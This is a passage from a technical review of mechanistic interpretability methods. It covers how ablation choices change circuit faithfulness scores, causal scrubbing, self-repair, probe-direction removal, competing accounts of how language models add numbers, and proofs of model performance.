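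The method for finding a circuit also matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searched for circuits in an image classifier, then searched again on shifted images of the same objects. The circuits from the two searches were more alike when the procedure left out components whose membership was unstable than when it was a standard one, except on one dataset of unusual images. This is a reason to distrust a circuit found on only one dataset, even when its faithfulness there is high.

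Counterfactual simulation works by changing a causal variable, and for most difficult tasks nobody has proposed one. On the multiple-choice exam, the only variable Huang and colleagues had was the position of the chosen option, and on ordinary prompts their method did slightly worse than a confidence score (0.785 against 0.810). *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on much harder material. Contestants get an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict from the model's internal states whether it would still solve altered versions. The organizers first tried two baselines that don't use a causal variable. Guessing gives 50%, a probe was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time.

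## Why ablation tests disagree with behavior and with each other

A circuit that works on one version of a task often scores badly on another. The score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network as well as on the circuit, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they found the wrong circuit. The same circuit can look nearly perfect or useless depending on the ablation method, and the higher-scoring of two circuits sometimes reproduces the network's behavior less well.

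### Scoring a circuit

Circuit faithfulness compares the full network's output with its output when everything outside the circuit is set to replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also measures completeness, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing it should do as much damage as ablating the whole network. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if the network has another route to the answer.

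Researchers can ablate whole components or the connections between them. A transformer component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a researcher can treat each earlier component's contribution to each later one as a separate connection. Ablating a component directly changes the input to every later component, while ablating a connection directly changes the input to only one.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation test of a circuit, including the replacement value, the word positions to ablate, and whether to ablate components or connections. No two of the seven well-known circuit studies it compares made the same six choices. One of them, the study that introduced the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components.

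Changing only the replacement value can change whether a circuit passes an ablation test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) scores its circuits by replacing the activations of excluded connections with those from a corrupted prompt, which has been altered to change the answer. On a task that involves completing a Python function's documentation, switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B to 0.00, while the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92. Circuits that survived a change of replacement value generally kept most of the network, which suggests that results depend more on the replacement value as more of the network is ablated.

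The formula for comparing outputs can also produce alarming scores. One common version divides the circuit's change in behavior between two prompts by the full network's change, and unfaithfulness is the ratio's distance from 1. If the network's preference for the right verb changes by 0.01 and the circuit's changes by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that extremely bad scores on single sentences usually came from such tiny denominators. On one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one.

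The result of an ablation test can depend as much on whether it keeps components or connections as on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. After reading a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers scored the connections that their search had selected under every condition they tried. When they kept only these connections, accuracy was between 12% and 62%. When they kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection, accuracy was between 51% and 99%. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use something like the second method.

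### When the worse circuit scores higher

These results show that scores vary, but a single test used consistently might still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. As a second measure of quality, they ran each circuit on 100 held-out prompts and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full network, including when the network was wrong.

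Their main faithfulness score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the full network gives to answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability the circuit gives it. A smaller divergence means a better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the circuit that agrees with the network less often has the better score.

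Some misranking is unavoidable because divergence compares the probabilities of all the answers, while agreement depends only on which answer is most likely. Suppose that the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008 but chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 chooses the same answer as the network, but its divergence is 0.49. The important questions are how often this happens and how much agreement a researcher loses by choosing circuits by their divergence.

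In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues used no search algorithm. They took published circuits for four tasks in small language models and replaced between one part and 75% of the parts with parts from outside the circuit, keeping its size constant. They then compared pairs of the edited circuits. The table gives the share of pairs that the faithfulness score misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
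|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than (complete a date with a later year) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring (complete a function's documentation) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (complete an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the score under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits no better than a coin toss, which would misrank at most half of them. In the pairs it misranked, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 26 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts.

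The comparison favors resampling, though, because Geng and colleagues also measured held-out behavior under resampling, so a circuit that performs well with resampled values has an advantage in both measurements. On Greater-Than, they also counted any later year as correct instead of requiring the network's own answer. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% is therefore strong evidence that the replacement value changes which circuit looks best, but weaker evidence that zero ablation leads to the wrong choice.

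The second experiment used circuits from four automated methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge-SP trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. Under resampling, the score misranked 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG.

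These mistakes lost an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. That is one or two of the 100 held-out prompts, so some of the misrankings are probably noise. The losses were larger under other replacement values. For Edge-SP under zero ablation, the score misranked 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points.

Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Under resampling, across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, a score based on how far the right answers lead the wrong ones misranked 16.4%, and a probability-based version of that score misranked 17.6%.

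### The altered context of the parts that remain

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs are replacement values, so they run under conditions that never occur in the intact network.

A small made-up network shows how this can mislead. The right answer is 0 or 1, but an early component adds an offset of 0, 2 or 4 to it, depending on the template of the prompt. Another component stores the offset. A third component, K, subtracts the stored offset from the sum and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5. The intact network is always right. Now suppose a researcher's circuit includes K but leaves out the component that stores the offset:

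- With zero ablation, K subtracts nothing. It is right when the offset is 0, and otherwise always answers 1, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is 67%.
- With mean ablation, K always subtracts 2. It is right when the offset is 2 and half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is again 67%.
- With resampling from a random prompt, K subtracts the correct offset a third of the time, and its accuracy is still 67%.
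- With resampling from a prompt with the same template, K always subtracts the correct offset, and its accuracy is 100%.

An alternative circuit that relies on a crude cue and needs no offset might be right 80% of the time under every replacement. It would score higher than the circuit containing K in three of the four tests, even though the network uses K.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on held-out prompts. They put back some of the original signals outside both circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, and counted a selection only if it also corrected the ranking on held-out prompts. They found such a selection for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the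 groups of excluded signals was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

These results are good evidence that context contributes to misranking. How much it contributes is less clear, because a search with up to 50 attempts might also overturn many correct rankings. Geng and colleagues point out that restored signals can also carry information the circuit doesn't compute itself, so they offer the method as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

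Lowering K's faithfulness score for omitting the stored offset seems fair if the goal is a circuit that works alone, since the network can't do the task without that offset. But the rival circuit scores higher because it is less like the network, so a researcher who picks the circuit with the higher score will end up with the wrong account of how the network reaches its answers.

### Circuits that get right what the network gets wrong

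In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a related paper from an overlapping team, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the prompts the network answers correctly from those it gets wrong. For each group, they measured how often a circuit gives the network's exact answer.

On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The best-known circuit for the task, found by hand, has 26 attention heads and a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. Its output matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Three automated methods found circuits that reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, whereas choosing randomly between the two names would reproduce about half.

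Average agreement can't reveal that a circuit fails to reproduce GPT-2's errors, because those errors are so rare. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of prompts and reproduce none of its errors. Circuits can also miss common errors. On school science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma-2 2B were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors more weight during the search for a name circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on prompts the model answered correctly from 98.7% to 91.0%.

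The gap arises partly because errors tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can change. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on science questions shrank and one reversed, but the gaps on the name task remained.

They then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a word position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.41 points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced a median of 29% of errors. When it was instead nudged toward the wrong name until it agreed equally often on correct prompts, it reproduced only 20%.

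Some of the missing heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object, changing "gave a bone to" to "gave a snack to", the enlarged circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. GPT-2's choice of name evidently depends partly on the object, which is irrelevant to the task.

The task is usually described as finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other. The 26-head circuit fits this algorithm better than GPT-2 does, partly because the search discarded the influences that make GPT-2 depart from it. A compact circuit with a high score may therefore make a network look more algorithmic than it is.

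One exception to the pattern is an automated circuit for the documentation task, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. The model was wrong on 35% of the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could match all of the model's answers and still reach them differently.

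### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

Keep-only tests say nothing about what the kept parts compute. The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* does test this, by exchanging only activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. It goes roughly like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm, and say which part of the network computes each variable.
2. For each part and each base input, pick another input at random on which that part's variable has the same value.
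3. Replace the part's activations with those from the chosen input. If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, use any input.
4. Make all these replacements together, and compare the network's average loss (its error) with its usual loss.

In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the hypothesis is that location L holds the sum of the first two. That sum is 4 for both the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [2, 2, 9], so replacing L's value in the base run with its value from the source run should leave the answer at 9. If L held only the first number, the swap would give 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and the loss would rise.

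This test is stricter than a keep-only test because it deletes information inside the circuit as well as outside it. But it can accept a false hypothesis if the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others. Suppose that a network should add x and y, where y is 0 or 1 equally often, but it outputs x + y + 1. Its error is always 1. A researcher proposes that the network ignores y, so the test swaps in y from random inputs:

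- Half the time, the source has the same y as the base, and the error stays at 1.
- A quarter of the time, the base has y = 0 and the source has y = 1. The network outputs x + 2 instead of x, an error of 2.
- A quarter of the time, the base has y = 1 and the source has y = 0. The network outputs x + 1, which is correct.

The average error is still 1, so the hypothesis passes, although y always affects the output. Comparing outputs input by input would expose the mistake, because half of the swaps change the answer. This kind of cancellation requires a network that makes errors. If the loss is already zero, no swap can lower it to offset the increases from other swaps.

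Averaging is still useful to someone who wants to explain why a network does well overall. They may not care about random noise in its individual outputs, and an input-by-input comparison would count every failure to reproduce that noise against the explanation. A compromise is to search for the worst set of swaps the hypothesis allows, although the result is then less informative about how wrong the hypothesis is on typical inputs.

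Like the swaps in the equality circuits, causal scrubbing can't test the inner workings of a part that the hypothesis treats as a single step. If the hypothesis says only that some part of the network sorts a list, any correct sorting method passes.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

If the scoring method affects which circuit a search returns, two different circuits for the same task may reflect the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this on the copying task by grouping words into four bands by how common they are in the models' training text. They added a mixed control group as a fifth condition and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of the five models, producing 75 circuits.

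The circuits looked specialized because those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands, and the circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. But overlap between repeated searches was also low. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of the connections for a given band appeared in all three searches. Yet a circuit from one search was just as accurate on another search's test prompts, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017.

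The connections that appeared for only one band were useful for every band. Adding them to the shared core raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, swapping internal states between prompts from different bands also made the output follow the source prompt at least 94% of the time.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their procedure could detect two mechanisms when a model has them. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and the procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes the result for word frequency fairly convincing, although they didn't look for specialization at particular word positions or inside components.

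The small remaining advantage for connections on their own band depended on the ablation method. It was statistically significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and it nearly vanished under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the larger models near chance, so it could hardly have revealed an advantage.

This complicates the earlier finding that GPT-2 small uses two distinct groups of circuits for subject-verb agreement, depending on the sentence template. Repeated searches on the same data can also find different circuits, so low overlap between the groups doesn't establish that they are separate mechanisms. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports a case in which a circuit that should have favored plural verbs instead favored singular ones when applied to another sentence. Such a difference in effect is better evidence of a second mechanism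 than a difference in connections.

### Compensation after ablation

Repeated searches may disagree partly because networks have backup pathways, some of which become active only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall led another to contribute more.

To measure this, researchers compare what a component adds directly to the answer's score with how far the score falls without it. If a head adds 2 points and removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, later components have made up for 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) did this for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million words and word fragments of training text, and then for models of other sizes and families. Later components compensated, though imperfectly, for the removal of many heads in the later layers.

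Compensation makes it hard to say which component is responsible for an answer, since it could be either the one that normally produces the answer or the one that takes over after ablation. Compensation is also odd because a network's components are never ablated in normal use.

### Removing one direction

Compensation hides a component's role even when the ablation removes the component completely. An ablation can also fail to remove what it targets. Researchers often train a probe to read a variable from a layer's activations, then delete the direction the probe uses. They tend to treat a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network needs the variable, and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't.

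Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the variable is usually still in the layer after the ablation. If a layer stores a yes/no variable twice, as in the earlier two-copy network, a new probe can read the variable from the second copy after the researcher deletes the first. The network's accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the rest of the network uses, but either way the ablation hasn't tested whether the network needs the variable.

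Jiang trained small networks of five designs on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), a shuffle of three objects, and how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it matched the original probe's accuracy in nearly every case. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced task accuracy by close to a third, although the new probe predicted depth as well as the original.

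A better test of necessity removes the variable from the whole layer:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed number of directions is gone.
4. Delete all these directions while the network runs, and compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions.

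The results reversed the earlier conclusion. On parity and the shuffling task, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the full set removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. In two larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, deleting the full set removed 71% and 89%, and deleting random directions removed less than 3%.

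The random comparison is needed because deleting many directions does damage whichever directions they are. On the bracket task, the probe still performed above chance after the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 directions, and removing 100 random directions lowered performance by 31–64%. Jiang therefore compares the damage at 32 directions, where the difference between the procedure and random removal is clear for three of the five designs and weaker for the other two.

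The full deletion can also fail to remove a variable. In the pretrained models, it brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and even then a linear probe can't detect a variable the network stores nonlinearly. In one run on parity, a new probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear copy of the variable, or one outside that layer.

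Refitting the probe takes little compute, and for the supposed carry variable in Llama it would show whether a probe can still read the carry from the rest of the layer after the plane is removed.

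## Networks that generalize without a compact description

A network can answer correctly on new inputs even though every short algorithm proposed for it matches only some of its internal behavior under intervention. Researchers then lack a compact abstraction, a high-level algorithm much shorter than the network that still matches it when they intervene on both. Anyone who wanted such an algorithm as a reason to trust the network must rely on its test scores alone.

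Addition in language models is the most studied example, and the two best-known accounts of it seem to contradict each other.

### Heuristic neurons and number dials

Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed the bag of heuristics, found that 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, about 1.5% of a layer, were enough for Llama3-8B to answer arithmetic prompts correctly. They automatically compared the inputs that excite each of these neurons with patterns such as "the first number is even", and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one pattern, with an overlap of 60% enough to count as a match. The 91% doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the patterns explain. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit it by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts.

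Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same skill as a single algorithm. They fitted a model's activations for a number a with nine quantities:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

C is a fitted matrix. The cosine and sine for each T give the position of a hand on a dial with T marks, and the linear term a gives the number's rough size. To add 27 and 64, the network would start the ten-mark dial at 7 and turn it by 4, which gives 1, the last digit of 91. The two-mark dial would show that the answer is odd, and the hundred-mark dial would point to 91. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

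A test of the account in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, started from a prompt with the wrong first number. It replaced that number's activations with the helix formula's values for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21 with the formula, compared with 8.34 with the right number's real activations and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

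Formulas built from the dials also reproduced roughly 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the step at which the network combines the dials for 27 and 64 into the dials for 91. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

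The answer depends partly on what counts as a heuristic. For the task of comparing quantities, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a rule that uses simple cues and doesn't implement the correct rule over all inputs. By that standard, a single dial is a heuristic, since the ten-mark dial can't distinguish 91 from 81. All the dials together, with the sum's rough size, do determine the sum. The Clock could therefore be a bag of heuristics that happen to give the right answer together. Some of the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' bag respond to a number's remainder after division, so they look like parts of a dial.

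In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group fires at its own period as the sum increases and writes to the directions that encode that period. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 86%. The rest of the network was intact, so this result concerns only one layer.

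The same neurons also handle questions about months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions into ordinary sums, and the model gave the predicted number, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60% of cases. This is fairly strong evidence of a shared addition mechanism, because the swap works between tasks with different kinds of answers.

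In this model at least, the two accounts mostly describe different levels. The dials describe what the layer encodes, and the neurons, each covering part of a dial, produce that encoding. But that doesn't make the accounts equivalent, and it isn't clear how many of the neurons that respond to ranges of answers or patterns of digits reduce to dials. A pure Clock also doesn't obviously explain why large numbers are harder, yet all three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study did worse on them. In Feucht and colleagues' experiment, the drop to 86% also came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and they suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

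Finding periodic number representations in a network doesn't show how the network uses them. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), these representations are universal across language models, but models trained from scratch on single-token addition can learn several strategies, and which one they learn depends randomly on the optimizer.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is written. In three Llama models, they ranked the most important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code. The three lists overlapped most at about 50–100 neurons per layer, which suggests a small shared core. They then paired prompts that had the same numbers in different formats, where the model solved one and failed the other, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the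 solved prompt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions.

They infer that the failures come from the state of shared neurons and not from separate circuits. The 97% result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Late neurons in a run that solves the problem already favor the right answer, so copying them may just transfer that answer. Their control, which copies activations from a problem with different numbers, can't rule this out because those activations would transfer a different answer.

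| Study | Models | Numbers | Intervention | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Set everything outside the circuit to its average | Faithfulness of 0.96 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | 0–99 | Replace activations with the fitted helix | 86% of the effect of real activations (GPT-J, best layer) |
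| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1–100 | Keep only 28 neurons in one layer's MLP | Accuracy of 86%, down from 95% |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and 1B | 0–999 | Copy neurons from solved to failed prompts | Over 97% of failures repaired (addition and subtraction) |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each divides by something different.

### Longer numbers

All these studies used numbers that the model reads as a single token, so they say little about how it carries from one column to the next. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers and write the answer digit by digit. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

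$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it will rarely go wrong at 1.51 but often at 0.99 or 1.01. The resulting errors are off by one, as most of the model's errors are.

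This candidate differs from the yes/no carry that swaps appeared to find in Llama. In Qwen's final layer, problems with the same carry but different values of Φ lie at different points along a continuous path. Much of the evidence comes from probes and maps of the activations, which can show information that the model doesn't use.

Errors in larger models are consistent with this. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2025 and earlier random addition problems with 1 to 100 digits per number and asked for just the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that had a code tool. In most errors, the model either shifted one number by a few places or got the carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

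The carrying errors looked independent of one another. Suppose a model gets each of these borderline carries wrong 1% of the time. A 100-digit sum has about 19 of them, so the model would avoid every such error only 83% of the time, even though it handles each column almost perfectly. Bie and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so the error pattern is consistent with noisy carry potentials but doesn't confirm them.

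GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three. Models that handle one-token sums well therefore generalize to new sums in that range, but not to addition in general. This makes addition a weaker example of the conflict. Part of what the Clock and the bag of heuristics leave unexplained may also be what makes the models fail on longer numbers.

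### What proofs leave unexplained

For a small network on a known task, researchers can measure more strictly what their explanation leaves out by using it to prove how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each network's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one less than it, then copies what it attends to.

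The trivial proof of accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of these inputs, but it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't cover. This amounts to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would lower accuracy most.

| Proof | Operations, about | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
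| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the matrices with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |

The short proofs need the details of the explanation. The 70.2% guarantee uses the fact that some parts of the computation barely vary, and a proof of about the same length without that fact guarantees only 34.9%. Proofs of similar length also gave tighter guarantees for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. Gross and colleagues count about a billion unexplained quantities in the trivial proof and about 8,000 in the last one.

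The explanation is right in substance, and the drop from 99.92% to 61% isn't evidence that the networks rely on something besides the algorithm. In the matrix that decides where the head attends, one direction is about 600 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise, but a proof has to assume that the noise adds up in the worst possible way. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point and 16 unexplained parts each shift the score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they typically add up to about 0.4, and the right answer still wins. But the proof can't rule out that they all go the same way and add up to 1.6, so it has to count the input as wrong. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

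A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation leaves out something the network does, or only that nobody can prove the omitted parts are harmless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) mentions a case in which the explanation was incomplete. For networks that had learned group operations, such as clock arithmetic, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length.

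The same paper tries to extend the method to a language model that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder, which learns to rebuild the activations of many layers from one set of features. For the full model, the error terms are still too large to guarantee anything. One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as responding to a single dominant feature. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies only about 30% of a neuron's total input. A training penalty on features sharing neurons raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so the overlap came largely from the choice of features rather than from the network. Raising it to 80% increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

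### Simplified models that diverge

Researchers also study simplified versions of networks in place of the originals. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the simplified versions behave like the originals. They trained transformers on balanced parentheses and code completion, with test sets that differed systematically from the training data. They then compressed the networks' internal representations with standard methods, such as keeping only the directions that vary most or grouping similar activations.

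The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input and less well on new kinds. In some cases the original generalized and the simplified version failed, and in others the simplified version generalized better. Both can happen if compression deletes something that rarely matters on familiar inputs. The simplified version fails if the deleted part handled a real exception to the rule and that exception becomes common, but it does better if the deleted part caused errors. The name circuit found by hand in GPT-2 is an example of the latter, since it reproduces few of the model's errors.

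A simplified version that generalizes better than the network is as misleading as one that generalizes worse, at least if the goal is to predict what the network will do.

### Several algorithms, none of which fits everywhere

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a list of candidate algorithms. The task was to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols. For example, someone who sees only whether passers-by carry umbrellas might track the likely weather to predict tomorrow's umbrellas.

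One study tested 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on sequences from 75 random processes. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities. But no single algorithm matched the models at every sequence length and on every process.

Dai and colleagues next altered activations in Qwen3-1.7B to carry what each candidate algorithm would have computed from a different sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. On a process whose latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, inserting values from the bigram rule, which predicts from the last symbol alone, steered the model almost as well as inserting the best possible predictor's belief about the state. On a process where the model had to combine many noisy symbols, inserting the bigram values had essentially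 no effect, although a probe could read the bigram prediction from the activations on both processes. Rules that weigh the last few symbols steered the model best overall. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use a limited window of recent symbols, even where tracking the hidden state for longer would give better predictions.

On the easy process, all the candidates converge to the model's predictions after about 1,000 symbols, so their behavior can't distinguish them. The hard process is more informative. There, the model's predictions came close to those of a simple windowed rule after only 64 symbols, while the other candidates' predictions still differed from the model's after 4,096.

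### Why no short algorithm fits

A search for a short algorithm may fail because the researchers tried the wrong variables, the network runs several mechanisms in parallel, its features overlap so that changing one also changes others, or the task has no short algorithm.

If the variables are wrong, replacing them with the right ones should improve the fit on all problems, including those the network gets wrong. The carry potential Φ allows a direct test. Problems with Φ = 0.2 and Φ = 0.98 both have a carry of 0, so a network that stores a discrete carry should behave the same after a swap between them. If it stores Φ with some noise, replacing 0.2 with 0.98 should make it carry by mistake more often.

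If a network runs several algorithms in parallel, each should fit almost perfectly on some identifiable group of inputs, and removing its parts should mainly hurt performance on that group. The two hidden Markov processes show something like this, and so do the heuristic neurons, whose removal hurts performance most on prompts that match their pattern. Whether a combination of several algorithms still counts as one description depends on how general a description must be.

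Overlapping features should interact, meaning that changing two of them together would have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Backup mechanisms also interact, but those interactions are between parts that do the same job, and a better choice of features wouldn't remove them. Overlap that comes from the choice of features should shrink when researchers look for less tangled features, as it did in the story-writing model.

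It is hardest to show that no short algorithm exists, because no general method can prove that a long description has no shorter equivalent. Short algorithms do exist for addition and for finding the largest of four numbers, though the network may not use them. None exists for naming capital cities, which follow no rule. For tasks between these extremes, researchers could measure how fast the description of the network grows as it covers more inputs. An algorithm stays about the same length from a thousand inputs to a million, while a list grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For addition, the evidence so far seems to favor parallel mechanisms combined with some badly chosen variables.

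### Whether competence implies an internal model

One might argue that a network that performs well across enough situations must contain a model of its environment, whether or not anyone has found it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim for agents that come close to the best possible result under a large set of changes to the environment. Any such agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to agents that pursue goals with many steps.

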